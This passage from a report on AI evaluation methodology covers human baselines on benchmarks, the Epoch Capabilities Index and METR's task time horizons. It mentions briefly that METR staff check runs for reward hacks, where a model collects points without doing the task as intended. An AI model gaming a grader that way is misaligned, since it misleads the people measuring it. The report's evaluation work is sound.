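The three expert lines for GPQA span nine points, but the crossing falls in the same month whichever one is used. Scores rose by more than 20 points between GPT-4o and o1-preview, so models passed most of the disputed range in a single step. On SuperGLUE, scores rose by only tenths of a point near the human line, so a two-point error was enough to remove the crossing.

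The date is less certain for the individual sciences. OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% on physics questions but 69.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry, so much of its overall lead over the experts came from physics. Without separate scores for OpenAI's chemists, it's unclear whether o1 had overtaken them, and "expert-level chemistry" might have a later date than "expert-level science".

### What the people were allowed to do

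A human score also depends on the test conditions, much as a model's score depends on elicitation. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for questions about images. They first read 101 papers introducing benchmarks of such questions. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave one but not the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

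They then ran their own tests, in which 153 people answered questions about 960 images from ten benchmarks. In some trials, people saw the image for 80 milliseconds, long enough for a general impression, and in others they could look for as long as they liked. The question came either before or after the image. In the main online test, each question had two possible answers.

| Condition | Human accuracy |
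|---|---|
| Brief glimpse, question afterwards | 66.9% |
| Brief glimpse, question first | 68.7% |
| Unlimited viewing, question afterwards | 75.8% |
| Unlimited viewing, question first | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards. Only six beat the people who knew the question beforehand and could take their time. Few benchmark makers would choose a condition as extreme as an 80-millisecond glimpse, so the full 14-point gap overstates the usual uncertainty. But showing the question before the image instead of after it raised people's scores by five points, even when they had as much time as they wanted.

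On a benchmark of small details in large images, the published human score was 98.95%, while people in this study never averaged more than 60.6%. They answered a sample of the questions on a fixed-size display without zoom, and some details may have been too small to see. The lower score might be appropriate for a milestone about eyesight at a fixed distance, but people should be able to zoom in if the milestone is about finding a detail in a photograph.

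Written tests raise the same issue when groups differ in how much time they have or whether they may search the web. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. MMLU's expert estimate couldn't meet this standard because it had no participants. OpenAI's o1 announcement reports that the experts had PhDs, but not how many there were or how long they had.

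### Does a rough line still work if it stays put?

One can defend a rough human score by arguing that a chart is meant to track change, which is visible against any fixed mark. In *Assessing artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, Avrin argues generally for keeping tests similar from one round to the next so that evaluators can follow the technology's progress. On this view, a human score that is two points too low does little harm as long as nobody changes it partway through.

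The arithmetic supports part of this defence. Raising SuperGLUE's human score from 89.8 to 91.8 multiplies every distance between two systems by 18.3/20.3, or 0.90. The systems stay in the same order and the jumps between them keep their relative sizes, so both versions show fast progress at the same times.

The crossing date depends on the human score, so an error in that score can make the date wrong. Keeping the score fixed at 89.8 would keep the date at January 2021, but it wouldn't make that date correct.

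Comparisons between domains fail too. SuperGLUE's human line comes largely from crowd workers, while MMLU's is an estimate of expert performance. Measured against these lines, AI appears to have mastered SuperGLUE's "nuanced language interpretation" in January 2021 and MMLU's "general knowledge" about three years later. If crowd workers are the baseline for both, the order reverses, since models passed them on MMLU in 2020 and on SuperGLUE a few months later. Even this comparison is uneven, because many of the SuperGLUE workers had been screened and given practice.

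A chart maker can show the uncertainty by drawing a band of plausible human scores and giving the dates when models enter and leave it. On SuperGLUE, models entered a band two points either side of the published human score in 2019 and were still in it after January 2021. On MMLU, they had entered a band of the same width by December 2023 and left it by September 2024, when o1-preview scored above its upper limit of 91.8%. On GPQA, models entered and left the 65–74% band within a single OpenAI announcement. A wide band can still give a narrow range of dates if models cross it quickly.

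### Average people, experts, champions and teams

"Human level" can refer to at least four milestones, and a chart needs a different line for each.

The right comparison group for the average person is a sample that resembles the general population. MMLU's crowd workers are a rough substitute, because they chose to do online tasks for small payments. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe* instead compares models with good 13-to-14-year-old students, roughly the top fifth of their age group, and finds that models overtook them in 2023–2024 wherever a comparison was feasible. That is about when models passed MMLU's expert estimate, and years after they passed its crowd workers. The date of a milestone depends on the test as well as the comparison group, so its definition has to include both.

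An expert milestone is usually the score of a typical qualified person working in their own field. GPQA's 65% is such a score, but it combines biologists on biology, physicists on physics and chemists on chemistry, so no single scientist would be expected to reach it on the whole test. A physicist who scored 65% on physics and matched the 34% of GPQA's skilled non-experts on the other two sciences would get about 44% overall, if the three counted equally. GPT-4o passed that level, with 50.6% on the harder Diamond subset, before o1-preview passed 65%.

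MMLU's human line of 89.8% describes a panel with a strong exam candidate for each of 57 subjects. A model that scores above it has more breadth than any one person, but may still know less than the leading specialist in each subject. A working team could set a higher line, because its members can check each other's answers. As a rough guide, in the majority-vote calculation for SuperGLUE, a group of five people who are each right 80% of the time is right up to 94% of the time.

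Beating the best person is a separate milestone, and people have usually used contests to decide whether a machine has reached it. Declerck and colleagues contrast the loosely estimated human scores on language benchmarks with IBM's chess match against Garry Kasparov and its *Jeopardy!* match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, where everyone knew whom the machine had to beat. Testing a hundred crowd workers, or a few dozen PhDs, gives very little information about how well the best people perform.

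A test that many people already take can place several of these lines on one scale. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rates its human competitors, and OpenAI placed its models among them in simulated contests. GPT-4o did better than 11% of competitors, o1-preview better than 62% and o1 better than 89%. A version of o1 with further training for programming contests reached 93%. By these results, models passed the median competitor in September 2024 but had not passed the champion. The average person's line would be lower than that of the median competitor, who enters programming contests, so models would have crossed it earlier. Few benchmarks have human results this detailed, though the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has begun to add human groups to the scale behind the ECI, in *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*.

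## One scale from many benchmarks

GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPT-5 scored 25% on the much harder FrontierMath. Averaging each model's scores wouldn't put the two models on one scale, because models that took easier tests would have an advantage.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability together. It uses an item response model, a method from educational testing that examiners use to compare students who took different tests.

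### The formula

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score on a benchmark as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point.

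ARC-AGI, the visual-puzzle benchmark, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Since 0.21 × 4.6 is about 0.97, its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.97), or about 72%. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so scores on it rise more slowly:

| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
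|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |

A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. So ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML separates models over a wider range.

Running the formula backwards turns a score s into an estimate of capability:

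C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

On ARC-AGI, a rise in the score from 70.5% to 73.5% raises the capability estimate by 0.7 points, while a rise from 93.5% to 96.5% raises it by 3.1 points because the curve is flatter there. A three-point error in the score, from a different prompt or a few wrong answers in the key, therefore shifts the estimate about four times as much near the top of the test. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect of such an error, but less so if the model has few of them or is near the ceiling on those tests too.

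### Linking tests through shared models

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope from the scores alone. An early ECI table from Epoch AI includes these results on three mathematics tests. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME exam, and the FrontierMath scores are for the tiers below Tier 4.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54% | – | – |
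| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
| o3-mini | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 25% |

No model in the full table has a score on both GSM8K and FrontierMath, but OTIS Mock AIME links them. GPT-4's scores show that OTIS Mock AIME is much harder than GSM8K, and GPT-5's scores show that FrontierMath is harder still.

Without overlap, no comparison would be possible. Suppose one group of models had taken only old tests and a second group only new ones. Adding 20 points to the capability of every model in the second group, and 20 to the difficulty of every new test, would leave each difference C − D, and therefore every expected score, unchanged. The results would fit a small gap between the groups and a huge one equally well.

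The link between two benchmarks can be weak even when some models have taken both. Five models in the table took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, scoring between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and 7% or less on OTIS Mock AIME. Both curves are fairly flat in those ranges, so these five models alone would give only a rough idea of how far apart the tests are in difficulty. The other 36 benchmarks in that version of the ECI supply more links.

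Ho and colleagues described the original version of the method in 2025. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A computer then adjusted these numbers to reduce the sum of the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This usually took a few seconds. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. When they loosened that rule, most estimates hardly changed, but more models got implausibly high or low ones.

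### Choosing a zero and a unit

Benchmark scores can't determine where the scale's zero is or how big its units are, because the formula uses only α × (C − D). Expected scores stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Temperature scales also need a chosen zero and unit, which Celsius fixes by setting the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100.

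Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap of 0.84 between them becomes 20 points, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's score of 1.60 in the paper converts to 125, close to the 126.2 in Epoch AI's figures from August 2026.

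Epoch AI says that an ECI value means nothing by itself. But the difference between two models' values is informative, and so are the benchmark scores that the formula predicts for each model. The scale has no maximum, and a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80.

The two anchor values are a convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a rough plan to keep them as it adds benchmarks. Other models can still move, because Epoch AI refits the whole table when new scores arrive. The early table and the August 2026 figures differ by up to several points:

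| Model | Early ECI | ECI in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 |
| o1 | 140.8 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 |

New scores may not explain the whole revision. The early table lists a model's reasoning settings separately, while the later one has a single value per model, and Epoch AI has also changed its fitting method. Among the models in both tables, the revision moves the first score above 145 seven weeks earlier, from Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5 June 2025 to o3 and o4-mini, released together on 16 April.

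### From one best fit to a range of values

The 2025 method gave each model a single best estimate of its capability. To draw error bars, Ho and colleagues shifted one model's capability until the total error of the fit rose by 5%. The bars show how tightly the scores constrain each estimate, but they don't correspond to a probability.

Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values. It draws thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and sets that match the scores well come up more often. A model's published ECI is its average over these draws, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Neither method uses release dates, so a rising trend in the index isn't built in. Ho and colleagues could therefore use their values to look for an acceleration in progress and to check what a forecast from September 2024 would have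 predicted.

The two methods also treat noise differently. Least squares counts a five-point miss equally on every benchmark and at every height. The Bayesian fit estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and assumes less scatter near 0% and 100%:

standard deviation = 2 × noise × √(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and the noise is the benchmark's standard deviation at μ = 50%. If ARC-AGI scores scattered by 10 points at 50%, they would scatter by about 4 points at 95%. But the curve is so flat at 95% that the smaller scatter would mean more uncertainty about capability, 4.4 ECI points compared with 1.9 at 50%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 10% and 90%.

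The intervals in Epoch AI's figures vary widely:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | none |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |
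| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because Epoch AI rescales every draw to put them at exactly 130 and 150. Their scores are as noisy as other models', but the noise shows up in the other models' intervals, which describe positions relative to these two. This noise has more effect on models far outside the range from 130 to 150, which is one reason Fable 5's interval is nearly three times as wide as GPT-5.1's.

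GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both set records on this scale, but their scores are only 0.3 points apart and have intervals seven to nine points wide, so it's unclear whether the frontier moved in the year between them.

### Is there a single ability to measure?

The formula gives each model a single capability number for all kinds of tasks. If models had quite separate abilities in law and geometry, for example, no single number could predict their scores on both.

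Benchmarks agree with each other fairly well. Epoch AI compared 17 of them in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. On average, Ho and colleagues' fit explained 71% of the variation in a benchmark's scores when the benchmark had more than 25 scores, and 81% when it had more than 40. Their capability values also track METR's task lengths closely.

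This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models differ so much in age. Older children read and run better than younger ones, but that doesn't make reading and running the same ability. Similarly, newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, and that alone would make most benchmarks agree.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for differences between models that a single number misses. The technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured about half the variation, and the benchmarks that counted most in it all had positive weights. The second, which barely stood out from random noise, was high for models that did well at office work and operating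 a computer but badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI had to fill gaps in the table of scores using the five most similar cases, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

The one-number fit's errors show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

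The large first component has two possible explanations. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" view, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" view, the abilities are separate, but benchmark scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic focused on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The distinction matters for milestones that the index doesn't test directly, because under the contingent view an ECI of 150 would be weak evidence about any skill that developers haven't worked on.

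Zhu (2026) built a similar scale in *The Price of Intelligence* to study the price of AI services, using 4,605 scores for 782 models. It ranks models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 of them. Zhu also estimated ability from the individual questions of each of five benchmarks. These estimates matched the full scale less closely, with a median correlation of 0.73 and a correlation of only 0.10 for chess puzzles. Too many scores were missing for Zhu to establish whether capability has one dimension or several.

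Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. They all use the general scale, so a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The separate indices show when a model is stronger in one field than its general score suggests. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scores below GPT-6 Astra overall but above it on software engineering.

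The ECI fixes the gap between its two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 20 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the most Claude-like models and GPT-5 is the least, so if Epoch AI added many more tests of computer use, the estimated gap between them would probably shrink before rescaling. Rescaling it to 20 points would then increase the distances between other models.

### How the choice of tests shapes the scale

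Each benchmark contributes one score per model to the fit, even though MMLU has about 16,000 questions and FrontierMath Tier 4 has never had more than 50. Splitting MMLU into two halves and entering both would double its weight without changing any question or answer. Ho and colleagues point out that results for individual questions would help, but many benchmarks don't release them. Counting by benchmark also means that a collection with five mathematics tests and one translation test would mostly measure mathematics. Ho and colleagues think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

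They also suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. With a slope of 0.21, a model at 150 has an expected score of 1.5% on a test of difficulty 170 and 0.2% on a test of difficulty 180. On 48 problems, those scores average 0.7 and 0.1 correct answers, so a result of zero is compatible with either difficulty. If the difficulty estimate is too high, the charted date for models reaching 50% on the new test will be too late.

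To see how much the choice of benchmarks matters, Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and refitted the scale each time. The median rate of progress was 0.54 of their units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64, so the choice of benchmarks could make progress look about a fifth faster or slower. Dropping benchmarks at random can't reveal a bias that all of the benchmarks share, such as a lack of long, messy tasks.

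Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers train their models for particular benchmarks. They compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress. About one in five random splits of the benchmarks gave a gap at least that large, so the difference could easily be chance.

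Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of this selection by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not they are flattering. In Zhu's data, which come from Epoch AI's collection, developers supplied 26% of the scores. They supplied 40% on the ten benchmarks that connect older models with newer ones, so the links between generations depend more on developers' scores than the rest of the scale does.

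### The order of models and the distances between them

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, on which a point represents the same difference everywhere. The formula guarantees this in one sense, because a 10-point rise always multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. On ARC-AGI the factor is about eight, which takes a model from 10% to 48%, or from 50% to 89%.

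But this regularity comes from using an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that goes flat at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data and predicted left-out scores about as well, yet it implies different distances between models that score near the ends of a test's range. The data therefore give no reason to prefer either spacing.

Distances on the scale don't always match people's impressions. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, GPT-4 was 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 was 1.0 units above GPT-4, though many people had found the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that this step felt smaller because OpenAI released several models between the two, or that the value for GPT-3 is unreliable because few early models have enough scores.

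Zhu's study shows that the distances between models can change even when their order barely does. Six of the ten benchmarks that link model generations behaved differently for models from different years, which could be due to leaked questions or to other differences between the generations. Removing those six left the order of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Zhu was measuring how quickly the price of a fixed level of capability falls, which depends on the distances between models. Removing the six benchmarks lowered that rate from 59% a year to 32% when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for error in those estimates, the rate dropped from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance.

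Zhu also found the estimates to be most precise for the best models, despite expecting saturation to make them least precise. The typical standard error was 0.187 for the least capable fifth of models and 0.084 for the most capable fifth. The number of scores per model explains most of this pattern, since developers and leaderboards run leading models on more benchmarks. The best models were also close to the maximum score on few benchmarks. Zhu measured saturation by how many frontier models score within five points of a benchmark's ceiling, and counted three saturated benchmarks out of 64, or six with a margin of ten points. Akhtar and colleagues counted many more, 29 of 60, but they included any benchmark on which the top models' scores are too close to separate, even far below the ceiling.

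Epoch AI's intervals, like Zhu's, are widest for old and little-tested models. Epoch AI's also widen at the top of the scale, while Zhu's don't. The widths aren't directly comparable, because Zhu fixed the scale with a benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI fixed it with two models.

An index can also change because its publisher redefines the scale. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) point out in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that Artificial Analysis rescales its composite index whenever it revises the benchmarks in it. Values from before and after a revision therefore don't belong on the same curve. To compare models released over more than two years, Zhang and colleagues fitted their own item response model to the individual benchmark scores, with GPT-4o at zero.

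### Placing people on the scale

An ECI of 150 doesn't tell a reader how a model compares with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to answer that by adding groups of people to Ho and colleagues' table as if each group were another AI model. It took their scores from published studies and sorted them by expertise. A "skilled generalist", for example, could be someone with a PhD answering questions outside their own field. The fit then gave each group a capability on the paper's original scale:

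| Group | Capability | When AI models passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not in this fit |
| Top performer | 4.53 | not in this fit |

GPT-5, the strongest model in the table, had a capability of 2.81. The expert date is later than the dates from single tests (September 2024 for GPQA, and December 2023 to mid-2024 for MMLU), although the Lab used human scores from both. One reason may be that the Lab included the original experts' score of 81.2% on GPQA Diamond. Those experts' answers had helped decide which questions went into that subset.

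Most groups had only two to four scores. The Lab's "top performer" combines the best GeoBench player with a mathematician who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of whom scored 90%. The mathematician's score covered MATH problems of every level, but the Lab compared it with AI models' scores on only the hardest level, which probably puts the line too high. One of the two scores for expert committees, from a finance benchmark, measures how often the experts agreed with each other.

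The groups also come out in a sensible order only because the Lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense. With all 38, the average human ranked above the domain experts. In the fit, a benchmark counts as hard if AI models do badly on it, and for a long time they did badly on simple puzzles and everyday physics. Ordinary people had taken those tests and done well, so they got credit for solving hard problems. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science tests, and scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, less than the 25% expected from guessing. When the Lab filled in estimated scores for the tests each group hadn't taken, most expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human still ranked higher than seemed right.

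The Lab stresses that it compared accuracy on specific, closed-ended tasks, and that matching experts on those tasks doesn't mean a model can replace them at work.

### Four abilities instead of one

In August 2026 the Lab fitted a new version with four abilities for each AI model and each human group. Every benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the expected score is

g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)

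where g is the score from guessing, the θs are the four abilities, the a's are the benchmark's weights and b is the bar that the weighted sum has to clear. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. People can now rank above AI models on puzzles and below them on science, which a single axis doesn't allow. The Lab named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | AI models compared with people |
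|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and a visual physics test | probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | long software and freelance tasks | about level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | older, mostly saturated tests | unknown, because nobody has run these tests on current models |

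The date when models reach "expert level" now depends on which ability is measured. On the single axis, models passed domain experts in 2025. On the scientific axis, every model since 2023 is above them, while on fluid intelligence the Lab expected models to pass them in spring 2027. The scientific result is hard to reconcile with GPQA, on which GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023 and experts scored 65%. Part of the explanation may be WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. PhD chemists got 43% of its chemistry questions right, compared with 81% for the best model. The Lab says the scientific axis reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

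Using four abilities instead of one predicted left-out scores much better but required more assumptions. Only 6% of the table was filled with scores, and at first, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. To get a single set, the Lab required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and biased the fit toward rating each new model above its predecessor in the same family. This bias builds in some of the progress over time that the ECI estimates from the scores.

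Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, with the best AI models still below the average human on fluid intelligence. Those four fit the scores as well as the other six did, so the data weren't enough to determine whether AI had passed the average person at this kind of puzzle by August 2026.

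## Human working time as the scale

Unlike the ECI, METR's scale uses a familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need to do a task. METR's chart runs from a few seconds to more than a working day.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a stated chance of success, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed.

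### Timing the people

METR first published the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. These are some of them:

| Task | Time for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
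| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a script to convert data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing financial trades about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

Most of the longer tasks come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks. Another seven come from RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 single-step tasks that take a person under a minute, to measure models as weak as GPT-2. A program scores every task.

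METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the longer tasks. They worked in the same computer environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than the others. METR's own staff did the single-step tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no usable measurement.

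Kwa and colleagues combined the successful times for each task with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If three people need 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the geometric mean is 76 minutes and the ordinary average is 110. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and they found that it predicted models' success better. RE-Bench tasks instead all count as eight hours long, and a model succeeds if it matches the average score people reached in about that time.

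Failed attempts don't affect a task's length, although people often failed more than half the time on the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues left failures out partly because many had causes that don't apply to a model. Some people got bored, and the payment scheme made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to another task.

### From success rates to a horizon

In the original study, each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Related tasks form a family, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A task from a family of four therefore counts half as much as a task with no related tasks.

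METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. It is the same kind of curve that the ECI uses, but the difficulty of a task comes from the human time instead of from AI models' scores. For one model, the fitted curve might be

log-odds of success = 3.6 − 0.6 × log₂(minutes)

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. The term log₂(minutes) counts how many times one minute has to double to reach the task's length, so it is 2 for a four-minute task and 6 for a 64-minute task. Each doubling lowers the log-odds by 0.6:

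| Task length | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 4 hours 16 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 17 hours 4 minutes | −2.4 | 8% |

This model's 50% horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so the log-odds must be ln 4, or 1.39. Solving 3.6 − 0.6 × log₂(minutes) = 1.39 gives log₂(minutes) = 3.69, so the 80% horizon is about 13 minutes, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

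The curve's height and slope determine all of a model's horizons. The 80% horizon is therefore calculated from the same curve rather than measured separately, so a model that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The curve in the example also implies a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a post for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, the study's lead author, estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks faulty.

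A 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can mean that a model solves half of them every time or that it solves each of them half the time. GPT-5's results were between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The task suites since March 2025

On the original suite, horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had repeated a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1, although o1's failures were on harder tasks. Longer horizons therefore seem to reflect better recovery from mistakes as well as more knowledge.

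In January 2026 METR switched to a larger task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, down from six of the earlier 14, and used estimates for the rest.

| Model | Horizon on the first suite | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
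|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

On the newer suite, older models' horizons shrank and newer models' grew, which made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The change also moved the date when the first of these models reached one hour from April 2025, with o3, to February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both dates are uncertain, since the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the newer suite runs from 32 to 106 minutes.

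Even the larger suite was soon too easy. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Simply adding results from the new tasks to the older curve would be a mistake, because the January revision had already changed GPT-5's horizon by 55% even though the model was the same.

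The November update also includes tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A horizon based on checkable tasks doesn't measure either skill.

### The software around the model

For each new model, METR first tests scaffolds on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Staff also look for reward hacks, in which a model gets the points without doing the task as intended, and rescore those runs.

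The January update gave METR a chance to measure the effect of its own software. It was moving from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the original tasks under both:

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
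| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria than with Inspect, by more than chance would explain. On the new suite the gap almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect. So the scaffold matters less than the choice of tasks. But a difference of a third, as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is larger than the lead many new models have over the previous record.

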